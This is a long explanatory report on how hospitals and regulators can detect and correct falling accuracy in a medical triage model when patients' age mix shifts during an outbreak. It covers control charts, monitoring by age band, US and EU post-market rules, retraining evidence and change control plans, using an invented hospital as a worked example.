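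In the outbreak, the invented hospital has about 60 urgent patients a week. The standard error is √(0.896 × 0.104 / 60), or 3.9 points, so the lower limit is 77.8%. The chart gives an alarm if the model catches 46 or fewer of the 60. At the certified sensitivity, this would happen by chance about once in six and a half years. At the new sensitivity of 83.2%, the model catches 50 on average, which is still above the limit. The chance of an alarm in any week is 12%, so the average delay is about eight weeks.

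With k = 2, the limit is 81.7% and the average delay drops to 2.3 weeks, but false alarms come about every 23 weeks.

### A cumulative sum chart

A weekly chart ignores last week's result, so three slightly bad weeks in a row leave no trace. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart keeps a running total. For sensitivity, the hospital updates it after each urgent patient:

S = max(0, previous S + m − k)

Here m is 1 if the model missed the patient and 0 if it flagged them. The reference value k (not the k used above) lies between the normal miss rate, 10.4%, and the rate the hospital wants to detect, 16.8%. In his university lecture slides, *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) puts it halfway, which gives 0.136 here. He notes that for measurements this choice detects the target shift sooner, on average, than any other chart with the same rate of false alarms. The exact optimum for yes-or-no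 outcomes is almost the same, at 0.134.

Each missed urgent patient then adds 0.864 to the sum and each flagged one subtracts 0.136, but the sum never falls below 0. Suppose the sum is 0 and the model catches the first urgent patient, so the sum stays at 0. The model misses the second, which raises the sum to 0.864. Three catches then lower it to 0.456, and another miss raises it to 1.32. In a normal week of 60 urgent patients, the misses and catches together lower the sum by about 1.9, so it keeps returning to 0. After the fall in sensitivity, they raise it by about 1.9 a week. The hospital gets an alarm when the sum passes a limit, h.

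A higher h reduces false alarms but delays detection of a real change. The manual by SAS, another software company, describes the usual way to choose h, which is to look up the average number of observations before an alarm. That number should be large when nothing has changed and small when something has. The table compares both kinds of chart for the invented hospital, assuming a constant 60 urgent patients a week. The figures for the cumulative sum are approximate.

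| Chart and limit | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly, 2 standard errors | 23 weeks | 2.3 weeks |
| Weekly, 3 standard errors | 6.6 years | 8.3 weeks |
| Cumulative sum, h = 5 | 16 weeks | 1.8 weeks |
| Cumulative sum, h = 8 | 2.1 years | 3.3 weeks |
| Cumulative sum, h = 10 | 7 years | 4.3 weeks |

The cumulative sum detects lost accuracy in half the time the weekly chart takes, with about the same rate of false alarms, one in six or seven years. These delays don't include the wait for outcomes. The hospital should add each day's patients to the sum only when it has outcomes for all of them. If it learns about flagged patients first, the early results will overstate the model's accuracy.

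In a simulation by Feng and colleagues, a cumulative sum chart monitoring a model that predicts blood pressure gave an alarm five patients after a large shift. The chart used the exact size of each patient's prediction error. A monitor that records only whether the model caught or missed each case gets much less information from each patient.

### One chart for each age band

In the example, overall sensitivity falls only because the age mix has changed, so the overall chart would give an alarm while separate charts for the three age bands would show nothing unusual. If the new disease also makes young patients harder to recognise, the chart for their band will move too. The hospital can therefore compare the overall and age-band charts to tell a changed age mix from a changed disease.

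A chart of overall sensitivity can fail to show a serious failure in one age band. Suppose an outbreak brings in older patients, so that the three bands make up 20, 30 and 50% of arrivals. Of 4,000 patients, 560 are urgent, and the model would normally catch 510 of them, or 91.1%. If its sensitivity among young adults falls from 70% to 50%, it misses half of the urgent patients in that band but still catches 502 overall. That is 89.6%, the same as the certified figure, so the overall chart shows no loss of accuracy.

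Separate charts for each age band detect a fall slowly because each covers fewer patients. To detect a fall from 70% to 60% among young adults, the hospital needs about 136 urgent patients in that band. Even in the outbreak that brings in many young people, only three urgent young adults arrive each day, so detection takes about 45 days. Three charts also produce about three times as many false alarms as one, unless the hospital raises their limits and accepts more delay. Dolin and colleagues point to statistical methods that control false alarms across many monitors at once.

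They also propose a test that does not need age bands chosen in advance. It labels each prediction right or wrong, then compares the combined pattern of patient characteristics and correctness before and after. It can detect when errors become concentrated in one kind of patient, even if the total number of errors is unchanged. But because each band has so few urgent patients, this test will usually need more data than a chart for a band the hospital already suspects.

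### When treatment changes the outcome

Successful treatment can make a correct warning look wrong. Feng and colleagues use the example of software that warns of low blood pressure within the next half hour. If staff respond by giving fluids and the pressure stays normal, nobody can tell afterwards whether the warning was mistaken or the treatment worked. Feng and colleagues conclude that the more effective a model is, the faster its accuracy will seem to decline.

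Suppose "urgent" in the invented hospital means that the patient would need intensive care within a day. In normal times the model flags 448 of 500 such patients, and prompt treatment keeps a quarter of the 448 out of intensive care, so the records contain only 336 correct flags, along with 52 missed patients. Measured sensitivity is then 86.6% instead of 89.6%, and the positive predictive value is 38.7% instead of 51.6%.

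An outbreak can reverse this error. If staff are too busy to respond to flags in time, treatment no longer prevents the outcome, and the records show the model's true sensitivity of 83.2%. The hospital would then measure a fall of 3.4 points, when sensitivity has really fallen by 6.4. Flags can also bias the figures upwards. For example, a doctor may send a patient to intensive care mainly because of the flag, and the records then count that patient as urgent.

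The problem is worst for models that predict a future event, such as sepsis or deterioration. It is much smaller for image triage, because treating a collapsed lung does not change the X-ray that the software analysed. Seeing the model's output can still influence reviewers, so the hospital should hide it from them.

Statistically, the cleanest solution is to withhold the model's predictions for a random group of patients and measure accuracy in that group. Feng and colleagues say the ethics of this need examination, and it would be hard to defend in an outbreak if staff believe the flags help. The alternative is to adjust for treatment with causal inference methods, which rely on strong assumptions that must hold for the whole monitoring period.

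*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that a hospital can sometimes ignore the effect of treatment if it monitors accuracy among patients with given characteristics instead of overall accuracy. This requires either that treatment decisions among patients with the same recorded characteristics be unrelated to what would have happened without treatment, or that the bias from treatment decisions stay constant over time. Both conditions are doubtful when a ward has twice its usual patients and a new disease to treat. The paper also finds that monitoring only patients who received standard care is most powerful when treatment decisions do not hide the areas where the model is failing. Feng and colleagues see no definitive solution yet.

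### Should statistical monitoring be standard?

Dolin and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI healthcare tools should be routinely monitored after deployment. They cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered tools had a plan for such surveillance, and they describe current monitoring as manual, sporadic and based on averages. They warn that patients may already have suffered significant harm by the time clinicians notice a decline in performance.

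A monitoring method is "statistically valid" in their sense if it has stated error rates, such as a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a given fall in performance. Their procedure first tests for changes in the data. If there is a change, a second test checks whether performance has fallen, and a third step searches for the patients most affected, so that the hospital can collect outcomes where they are most useful.

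The paper discusses three alternatives to its tests. Models that update themselves continuously need frequent confirmed outcomes and leave no fixed version to audit. Bayesian methods that estimate when a change happened depend on prior assumptions that hospitals can seldom justify, and do not show which patients are affected. Conformal prediction, which gives a range of plausible answers for each patient, tends to reveal a problem only after those ranges have widened. The paper's tests assume that patients within each period are independent, which is doubtful in an outbreak.

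The main practical objection is the work involved. Healthcare Dive mentions the labour needed to manage AI tools among the reasons hospitals find them hard to adopt. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, says that surveillance after deployment is essential but rarely funded and even more rarely mandated. In the invented hospital, reviewing 85 charts at ten minutes each would take about 14 hours of clinicians' time each day during the outbreak.

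But nearly all of that cost comes from collecting outcomes. Stating the error rates adds almost nothing to it, and can save a hospital from useless work. A small hospital that calculates it has a 20% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy within a month may decide to pool its results with its neighbours' or leave outcome monitoring to the manufacturer. Without the calculation, it might treat a year without alarms as evidence that its model was safe. The case for stating error rates is therefore stronger than the case for making every hospital do its own monitoring.

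### What hospitals do now

In a 2024 national survey, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in their electronic records, according to ASTP, the US government's office for health information technology. Of these hospitals, 82% had evaluated accuracy for at least some models, and 79% carried out some evaluation or monitoring after introducing them. Only 58% did this follow-up for all or most of their models, and 18% of respondents did not know whether their hospital did it.

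Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) analysed the same survey in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* and found that 58.1% of hospitals monitored models after implementation, which evidently corresponds to ASTP's figure for all or most models. They also found that the share checking accuracy for all or most models rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024.

Only about half of the hospitals responded, usually through their head of information technology, and the published percentages do not show how often anyone checked or whether they looked at unflagged patients. Interviews suggest that much of this monitoring is limited. For *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (2025), Owens, Griffen and Damaraju interviewed 21 clinicians, computer scientists and other experts, and found no example of a well-resourced, structured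 maintenance plan, even at large academic hospitals. A senior informatics doctor said their institution had monitored nothing five years earlier, then decided to check each model at least once a year. Another interviewee described a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months before a researcher happened to notice.

The experts were recruited partly through personal contacts, so they may not be typical. Still, the interviews and the survey are consistent if many hospitals count an annual look at a dashboard as monitoring. A yearly check could miss an entire outbreak, and many hospitals are exposed. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 70% of all US hospitals used AI to predict inpatients' risks in 2025.

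There seems to be no published prospective trial comparing hospitals with and without outcome monitoring, so nobody knows how many missed patients it would prevent. Feng and colleagues noted in 2022 that most studies of monitoring methods used simulations or one private dataset. A recent study, *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tests a shared monitoring service by simulation and mentions only a few reports from working systems. The review *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes one real case, in which a diagnostic model for COVID-19 kept an AUROC of about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use, ranging from 0.66 to 0.74 across quarters of that period. Without the number of patients in each quarter, readers cannot tell whether the model's performance changed.

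### A combined schedule

As Kore and colleagues suggest, a hospital can use alarms about its patients to decide when to pay for expert review. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends fixing warning and stop thresholds in advance, each tied to an action such as investigation or temporary suspension. The schedule below does this for the invented hospital. The limits are illustrative, and a real hospital should test its own on past records before using them.

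| What the hospital checks | How often | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patients in each age band | Weekly | Chi-square above 13.9 once, or above 5.99 two weeks running | Recalculate sensitivity and specificity for the new age mix the same day |
| Recalculated sensitivity | After each age alarm | At least 3 points below the certified figure | Review all unflagged patients, starting with those from the week of the alarm |
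| Unflagged patients who died or entered intensive care within a day | Daily | Any case | Clinicians read the chart and record the patient's age band |
| Random tenth of other unflagged patients, drawn from every band | Weekly | Clearly more missed cases than usual in one band | Review all unflagged patients in that band |
| Cumulative sums, overall and by band, during full review | Each day with complete outcomes | Overall sum above 5, or a band's sum above its own limit | Warn triage staff and look for a common cause among the missed patients |
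| Overall cumulative sum | Each day with complete outcomes | Above 8 | Decide whether to suspend the model |

A limit of 5 gives a false alarm every 16 weeks, which is too often for a chart that runs all year but acceptable here because the full review runs for only a few weeks at a time. The random tenth is far too small to detect the fall by itself during a wave, but it gives the hospital a baseline for its own patients and some chance of noticing a change in the disease that does not affect the age mix.

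If the age mix changed completely on a Monday, the hospital would have its age alarm by the following Monday and the recalculated sensitivity that afternoon. Reviewers would then begin with the first week's charts. The cumulative sum would pass 5 after about 13 days of arrivals on average. Outcomes take another week, so the warning would reach staff about 20 days after the change. For the nearly two weeks between the recalculation and the warning, the hospital would have to rely on the recalculated sensitivity.

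## What regulators require after sale and how a model can be corrected

A certificate does not lapse when a hospital's patients change. It loses force early only if FDA acts against the product or, in Europe, the notified body suspends, restricts or withdraws the certificate.

The rules are less clear about who has to notice the change. US rules require manufacturers and hospitals to report certain harms, but do not generally require anyone to compare current patients with the test set. European rules are stricter for manufacturers, who must actively collect data on how their devices perform. In practice, the hospital has the patients' ages and the manufacturer has the test results, so neither can calculate the effect alone.

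### What counts as a reportable event in the United States

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) summarises the US reporting rules, which date from 1995. A manufacturer must report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. It normally has 30 days to report, or five working days if the problem needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but can choose whether to report malfunctions. FDA keeps the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

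Suppose an urgent 30-year-old waits three hours without a flag and dies. If the missing flag may have contributed, the hospital must report the death. But even a model that works as designed misses some urgent patients. The hospital therefore couldn't tell from any single case among the 57 missed in the invented outbreak that the model was missing a larger share than before.

Babic and colleagues argue that neither covariate shift nor concept shift fits FDA's category of "malfunction". But 21 CFR 803.3 defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications, which include claims made in the labelling. A model labelled with 89.6% sensitivity whose sensitivity has fallen to 83.2% has arguably failed to meet such a claim. The manufacturer could answer that the label gives the result of one test, and that the locked model would still score 89.6% on the patients in that test. This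 answer is probably the better one for labels that only report test results. Under either reading, someone has to measure a fall in sensitivity before anyone can report it.

The database itself contains very little about triage. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to 823 cleared AI devices. Two products, one that identifies bacteria and one that measures blood glucose, account for 594 of the reports. Image triage and notification software, which FDA files under the product code QAS, accounts for two. (The paper also says that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, but by its own counts the four most-reported product codes produced only 82%.)

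Two reports in 14 years could mean that image triage software seldom harms anyone, or that staff seldom connect a late diagnosis with the software's failure to flag the case. MAUDE data can't be used to tell which, because they don't include how often hospitals use a device. All of the reports omit the place of the event and 32% omit the date, so a researcher could not reliably check whether missed cases clustered during an outbreak.

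FDA has a stronger tool in Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which allows it to order a surveillance study of a class II or III device whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. It could order a manufacturer to track sensitivity by age, but only for one product at a time and only after deciding that there was a reason to.

### FDA's papers on drift impose no duties

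FDA has published three documents since January 2025 that bear on changing patients, and none of them binds anyone.

The first, FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), recommends how to manage risk over a device's whole life. It is marked "Not for implementation" and was still a draft in July 2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* puts the final version on the B-list, which is for guidance the agency will publish "as resources permit". The final version would also contain recommendations rather than requirements.

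The second, FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025), is about drift and was released on 30 September, according to Newberger's *Request for Comments* (2025). FDA lists patient demographics among the causes of declining performance, and says that tests on past data are not designed to predict how a device will behave in a changing environment. It asks what should trigger a closer evaluation and how companies respond when performance falls. The comment period closed on 1 December 2025, and FDA does not appear to have issued a rule or guidance based on the replies.

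The third is a discussion paper on generative AI, which FDA (2026) released on 18 August. It covers products such as a chatbot that asks about symptoms and advises whether to go to hospital. Most triage models on sale produce only a score or a flag, so the paper does not address them directly, but its treatment of triage also applies to them. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), FDA is considering both under-escalation, which may delay needed care, and over-escalation, which may cause unnecessary care, strain on resources, anxiety and a loss of trust. In the invented outbreak, the model misses a larger share of urgent patients but raises 300 false flags instead of 421, so a regulator that looked at only one of these harms would misjudge the change.

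FDA also asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more monitoring after sale, as quoted in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the ways a manufacturer could do this monitoring: repeat the original benchmark tests at intervals, have clinicians review a sample of real cases, or watch for drift. Repeating the benchmark makes sense for a chatbot whose underlying model may change without notice. It would not detect an age shift, because a locked model gets the same result on the same test even when the ages of its actual patients have changed.

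According to FDA's official page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* sets no expectations and does not address whether FDA has the legal authority for the ideas it discusses. Lenz (2026) writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the post-market controls may need new powers. She points out that under current quality rules, a design change triggers new verification after release, but performance can drift without a design change. A shift in patients' ages can cause this kind of drift because the patients change while the device stays the same.

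### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European medical device regulation, (EU) 2017/745, requires manufacturers to gather and analyse data on a device's performance throughout its life, following a written surveillance plan. For the risk classes that include most triage software, they must also update a safety report every one or two years. As adopted in 2017, the regulation includes deterioration in a device's performance in its definition of an "incident", which fits a fall in sensitivity more naturally than the US term does. Article 88 also requires manufacturers to report statistically significant increases in incidents that are not serious in themselves, if the increases could significantly affect the balance of benefits and risks.

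As written, this comes close to requiring a control chart. But the manufacturer can only count the incidents it knows about, and a hospital that doesn't check unflagged patients can't report the cases the model missed. The regulation also doesn't specifically require monitoring patients' ages, so a company could lawfully run a surveillance system that doesn't track age.

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act adds a similar monitoring duty for high-risk AI systems, which include emergency patient triage systems and medical devices that a notified body must assess. In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists by name, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 26 will require hospitals to monitor the system according to its instructions and tell the manufacturer about risks. A hospital that controls the input data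 must also make sure the data are sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. This requirement will be a weak safeguard if the intended purpose covers adults of every age.

Great Britain's own surveillance regulations, in force since June 2025, also require manufacturers to collect data after sale and report serious incidents. Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, writes that the UK, the EU and the US were each shifting more oversight of medical AI into real-world use in 2026, through conditional authorisation and monitoring duties. He warns that this will benefit patients only if regulators enforce the monitoring and somebody pays for it. His description of the US fits the direction of policy better than the law, because the FDA's recent papers contain questions and proposals rather than requirements.

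### Corrections that take hours or days

Once a hospital knows that a model is missing more patients, it can act without waiting for a regulator, and it needs no permission to use settings the manufacturer has provided. Under US law, a manufacturer must file a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. A manufacturer that relabels or adjusts a device to reduce a health risk must also report the change to the FDA within ten working days.

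The table shows the effect of each quick correction in the invented outbreak, with 4,000 patients, 340 of them urgent. The lower threshold is assumed to raise sensitivity among patients aged 18–44 from 70% to 85% and reduce specificity from 95% to 85%.

| Correction | Urgent patients flagged | False flags | New US application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or a warning only | 283 | 300 | No |
| Exclude patients aged 18–44 | 199 | 186 | No, if the hospital applies a filter |
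| Lower the threshold for ages 18–44 | 301 | 528 | No for a setting already cleared, otherwise probably |
| Switch the model off | 0 | 0 | No |

A warning is the fastest correction. The hospital can issue one on the day it recalculates the model's sensitivity, and the manufacturer can write to all its customers. The warning should be specific, for example that the model misses three in ten urgent patients under 45, so staff should not be reassured when it does not flag a patient in that age group. A vague notice that accuracy "may be reduced" could lead busy nurses to ignore correct flags during a surge. In the invented example, the model already missed three in ten urgent young adults before the outbreak, so the manufacturer could have printed this on the label from the start.

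Excluding an age band takes a little longer because someone has to set a filter. Judging this correction by the model's figures would mislead the hospital. Without the young adults, the model flags 199 of the 220 urgent patients it still scores, a sensitivity of 90.5%, which is higher than the certified figure. But it no longer flags 84 urgent young adults it would have flagged before. Exclusion helps these patients only if the software was making nurses less careful, so that nurses find more urgent young adults without it than with it. Excluding children in an adult department is easier to justify because the hospital has no measured accuracy for them.

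Lowering the threshold for young adults finds 18 more urgent patients but adds 228 false flags, or about 13 for each extra patient found. The hospital needs results by age at the new threshold. It can take these from the original test if the disease presents as before; otherwise, it needs confirmed outcomes. A lower threshold finds missed patients only if the model still ranks urgent patients above the rest, as the studies of adult software on children showed.

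Workload may explain why a hospital would accept the ratio of 13 to one now but not before the outbreak, when the ratio was the same. With the original test mix, the lower threshold would have raised the number of flags per 4,000 patients from 869 to 992. With the outbreak mix, the lower threshold produces 829 flags, which is fewer than staff were used to, provided that there are no more patients and no fewer nurses than before.

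Some products let hospitals choose among thresholds the manufacturer has tested, so a hospital can switch the same day. Manufacturers are less likely to offer a separate threshold for one age band. A hospital that adds one itself may take on the manufacturer's legal obligations, because Article 16 of the European regulation applies them to anyone who modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance.

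Switching the model off is as easy as issuing a warning, and Michigan's committee did it within a month of its first COVID-19 patient. It belongs later in the sequence because it can do the most harm. Hospitals should compare the model with triage without the software, not with its certified sensitivity. If nurses working alone would recognise three-quarters of the 283 urgent patients the model flags, switching it off would delay about 71 urgent patients to spare staff 300 false flags. At most hospitals this would do more harm than good, even though the model's sensitivity has fallen well below the certified figure. Switching off becomes worthwhile when there are so many flags that nurses have stopped answering them, which a hospital can establish from response times without knowing whether any flag was right.

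A hospital that hides the flags should keep the model running in the background if it can. Staff can then compare the scores with outcomes to help decide when to turn the flags back on. Staff can't act on hidden flags, so treatment prompted by a flag no longer changes the outcomes used to check the model.

### What retraining achieved in Perth

Retraining is the slowest correction and is normally the manufacturer's job. The best evidence on how often to retrain comes from a children's emergency department. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital in Western Australia between July 2018 and June 2024. Their model predicts at triage whether a child will be admitted. They trained it on the first year of data, then simulated its use over the next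 five years with retraining schedules ranging from weekly to never.

The main outcome was the error in the predicted number of beds needed each day. The researchers added up the predicted chances of admission for each day's patients, compared the total with the number admitted that day, and averaged the size of the errors. For example, if three children have predicted chances of 20%, 50% and 90%, the predicted need is 1.6 beds, and if the hospital admits two of them, the error is 0.4. The hospital admitted about 38 children a day.

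| Retraining | AUROC | Average daily error, in beds |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every two months | 0.841 | 2.88 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.69 |
| Every six months | 0.840 | 3.53 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

In the first half of 2024, the model that was never retrained was wrong by 10.6 beds a day, more than a quarter of all admissions, while the version retrained weekly was wrong by 1.8. Without retraining, the model's AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.799 over the five years, so a hospital that monitored AUROC alone would have missed a serious failure of calibration.

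Williams and colleagues call monthly retraining "non-inferior" to weekly. They found no significant difference between the two, which is weaker than showing equivalence, but a gap of 0.16 beds would not matter for ward planning. The figures for long intervals are harder to interpret. Retraining every three years did as well on AUROC as retraining every week, probably because there was room for only one such retraining and it happened to come at a good time.

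The results provide little evidence about the effect of an age shift. The drift grew from January 2022, around the time of Western Australia's first large COVID-19 wave. The biggest contributors were changes in how admission related to triage priority, the complaint, repeat visits and the part of the department to which staff sent the child. Age was an input to the model but was not one of the biggest contributors. In the second quarter of 2020, when daily visits dropped to 128 from 186 at the end of 2019, the weekly model's error was only 2.0 beds. Even with weekly retraining, the error reached its highest level, 5.0 beds, in the third quarter of 2021, when daily numbers varied most.

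The results also do not show that retraining would restore a triage model's sensitivity. The weekly model identified only 45% of admissions at its threshold, and the versions retrained every six months or less often identified between 41% and 49%. Retraining kept the predicted total of admissions accurate without making the model much better at identifying which children would be admitted. That was enough for planning beds, the model's purpose, but it would not be enough for deciding who is seen first.

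*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a second study from the same group, supports the same conclusion. The study trained a model on 2016 and 2017 visits to a Perth hospital that treats both adults and children, then tested the model on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. Half-yearly retraining cut the bed error from 7.4 to 4.0 and raised specificity from 90.8% to 95.4%, but sensitivity fell from 65.6% to 64.5%. The age mix barely changed, and its stability index stayed below 0.02 throughout.

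The researchers retrained on all earlier data and warn that this can leave a large recent shift underrepresented. Based on their visit counts, patients from the first quarter of 2022, which brought the worst decline, would have made up only about 4% of the data at the next quarterly retraining. Training only on recent patients gives an outbreak more weight but leaves fewer cases to learn from. In Munich, models retrained on first-wave data often did worse afterwards.

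Fully retraining the children's model would take about five minutes on four powerful processors, but getting confirmed outcomes takes longer, especially for sepsis. The manufacturer would then have to test the new version and, without an approved plan, usually file a new application. FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers, and the H1N1 wave in Ontario would have been over by then.

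### A change control plan for an age shift

A predetermined change control plan can avoid that wait. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan cover the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. FDA reviews the plan as part of the device's application.

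A plan for the invented model might cover the lower threshold for young adults as follows. The limits are illustrative.

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Planned change | A lower threshold for ages 18–44, within a stated range, with no change to inputs or intended use |
| Trigger | Patients aged 18–44 exceed 45% of arrivals at ten participating hospitals in two consecutive weeks |
| Test | Run the new threshold in the background on outbreak patients with confirmed outcomes, including unflagged ones |
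| Pass mark | In this age band, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity lies above 75% and that for specificity above 80% |
| Release | Update the labelling, tell every hospital, keep the old threshold available |
| Impact | About 13 more false flags for each additional urgent patient found |

When young adults make up 45% of arrivals, the model's overall sensitivity would have dropped to about 87%, so the trigger comes well before the full outbreak mix. If the new threshold catches 85% of urgent young adults, the manufacturer needs about 130 such patients for an 80% chance of passing the test. One hospital with 100 arrivals a day would take 58 days to see that many. Ten such hospitals would take about six days, plus another week to confirm the outcomes. Each hospital would have to review the charts of about 41 unflagged young adults a day during the surge, which would take nearly seven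 hours at ten minutes a chart. Agreements to share data and pay for this work would have to be in place beforehand.

The plan could also allow retraining with the same inputs and the same definition of urgency. If "urgent" means death or intensive care within a day, the plan can still be used in an outbreak of a new illness, because the outcome does not depend on the diagnosis. A plan for a model that detects bacterial sepsis, however, would have no reference standard for patients with a new virus.

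The plan could not extend the model to children if the device is cleared for adults, since that would change the intended use. It could not add a new input, such as the result of a test for the outbreak virus, unless the manufacturer had described in advance the input and how to validate it. FDA's August 2025 guidance explains when a modification still requires a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

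The greatest limitation is timing, because a manufacturer without a plan when an outbreak begins must apply for one, which takes about as long as applying for the change itself. Plans can also need correcting. For example, if a company set the trigger at 45% and the share stopped rising at 43%, it could not use its approved remedy. RAPS (2024) reports that FDA expects manufacturers to learn from using their plans and to want changes as a result.

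Article 43 of the EU AI Act is similar. Changes that the manufacturer defined at the first conformity assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they need no new assessment under the Act.

### Stricter testing or conditional approval

Regulators could respond to age shifts by requiring better evidence before sale or by granting approval on condition that the manufacturer monitors the model afterwards.

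Stricter testing would require enough urgent patients in every age band. Much of the difficulty lies in how manufacturers compose the test set, although the usual objection is cost. As calculated earlier, estimating sensitivity to within 5 percentage points would take about 320 urgent young adults, and the invented test has 60. It would take only 196 urgent middle-aged patients and 73 older ones, so the whole set would need about 590 urgent patients, roughly 90 more than it has. Finding the extra young adults is easy if urgency is defined as admission to intensive care, but expensive if physicians must read each chart. A regulator that wanted separate results for people over 90 would need a larger total.

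With such results, a hospital could recalculate the model's error rates on the first day of an age shift, sooner than monitoring would allow. But no test before sale can measure how a future disease will present.

Innolitics sells regulatory services to manufacturers and has long lobbied for the exchange FDA is now considering. It argues that a study before sale covers one population at one moment, while monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. This argument is good for new diseases but weak for age shifts, because anyone with results by age band can predict their effect. Innolitics also claims that any serious manufacturer will monitor its product anyway, but in the review that Dolin and colleagues cite, only 9% of FDA-registered tools had a surveillance plan.

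An FDA pilot called TEMPO is a partial precedent for conditional approval. According to MedTech Dive, companies in the pilot collect real-world data while exempt from the requirement for authorisation before sale. For ordinary applications, Lenz notes that existing guidance already allows evidence collected after sale to fill some gaps, but that in her firm's experience the FDA has been reluctant to accept it in place of evidence collected before sale. This reluctance is understandable, because patients bear the risk while the evidence accumulates, and a regulator may find it hard to withdraw software that hospitals have built into their routines, particularly during a surge.

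Reporting results by age band and monitoring after sale address different failures, so trading one for the other makes little sense. Results by age band should come first because they take little extra work where the manufacturer already has them. FDA could begin by requiring the public summary to include, for each age band, the four counts a hospital needs to recalculate the error rates. FDA should then make monitoring a condition for what the test cannot cover. The condition would need to set a deadline in days for reporting findings, because a manufacturer that only has to report annually could comply in full and still deliver its findings months after the outbreak had ended.
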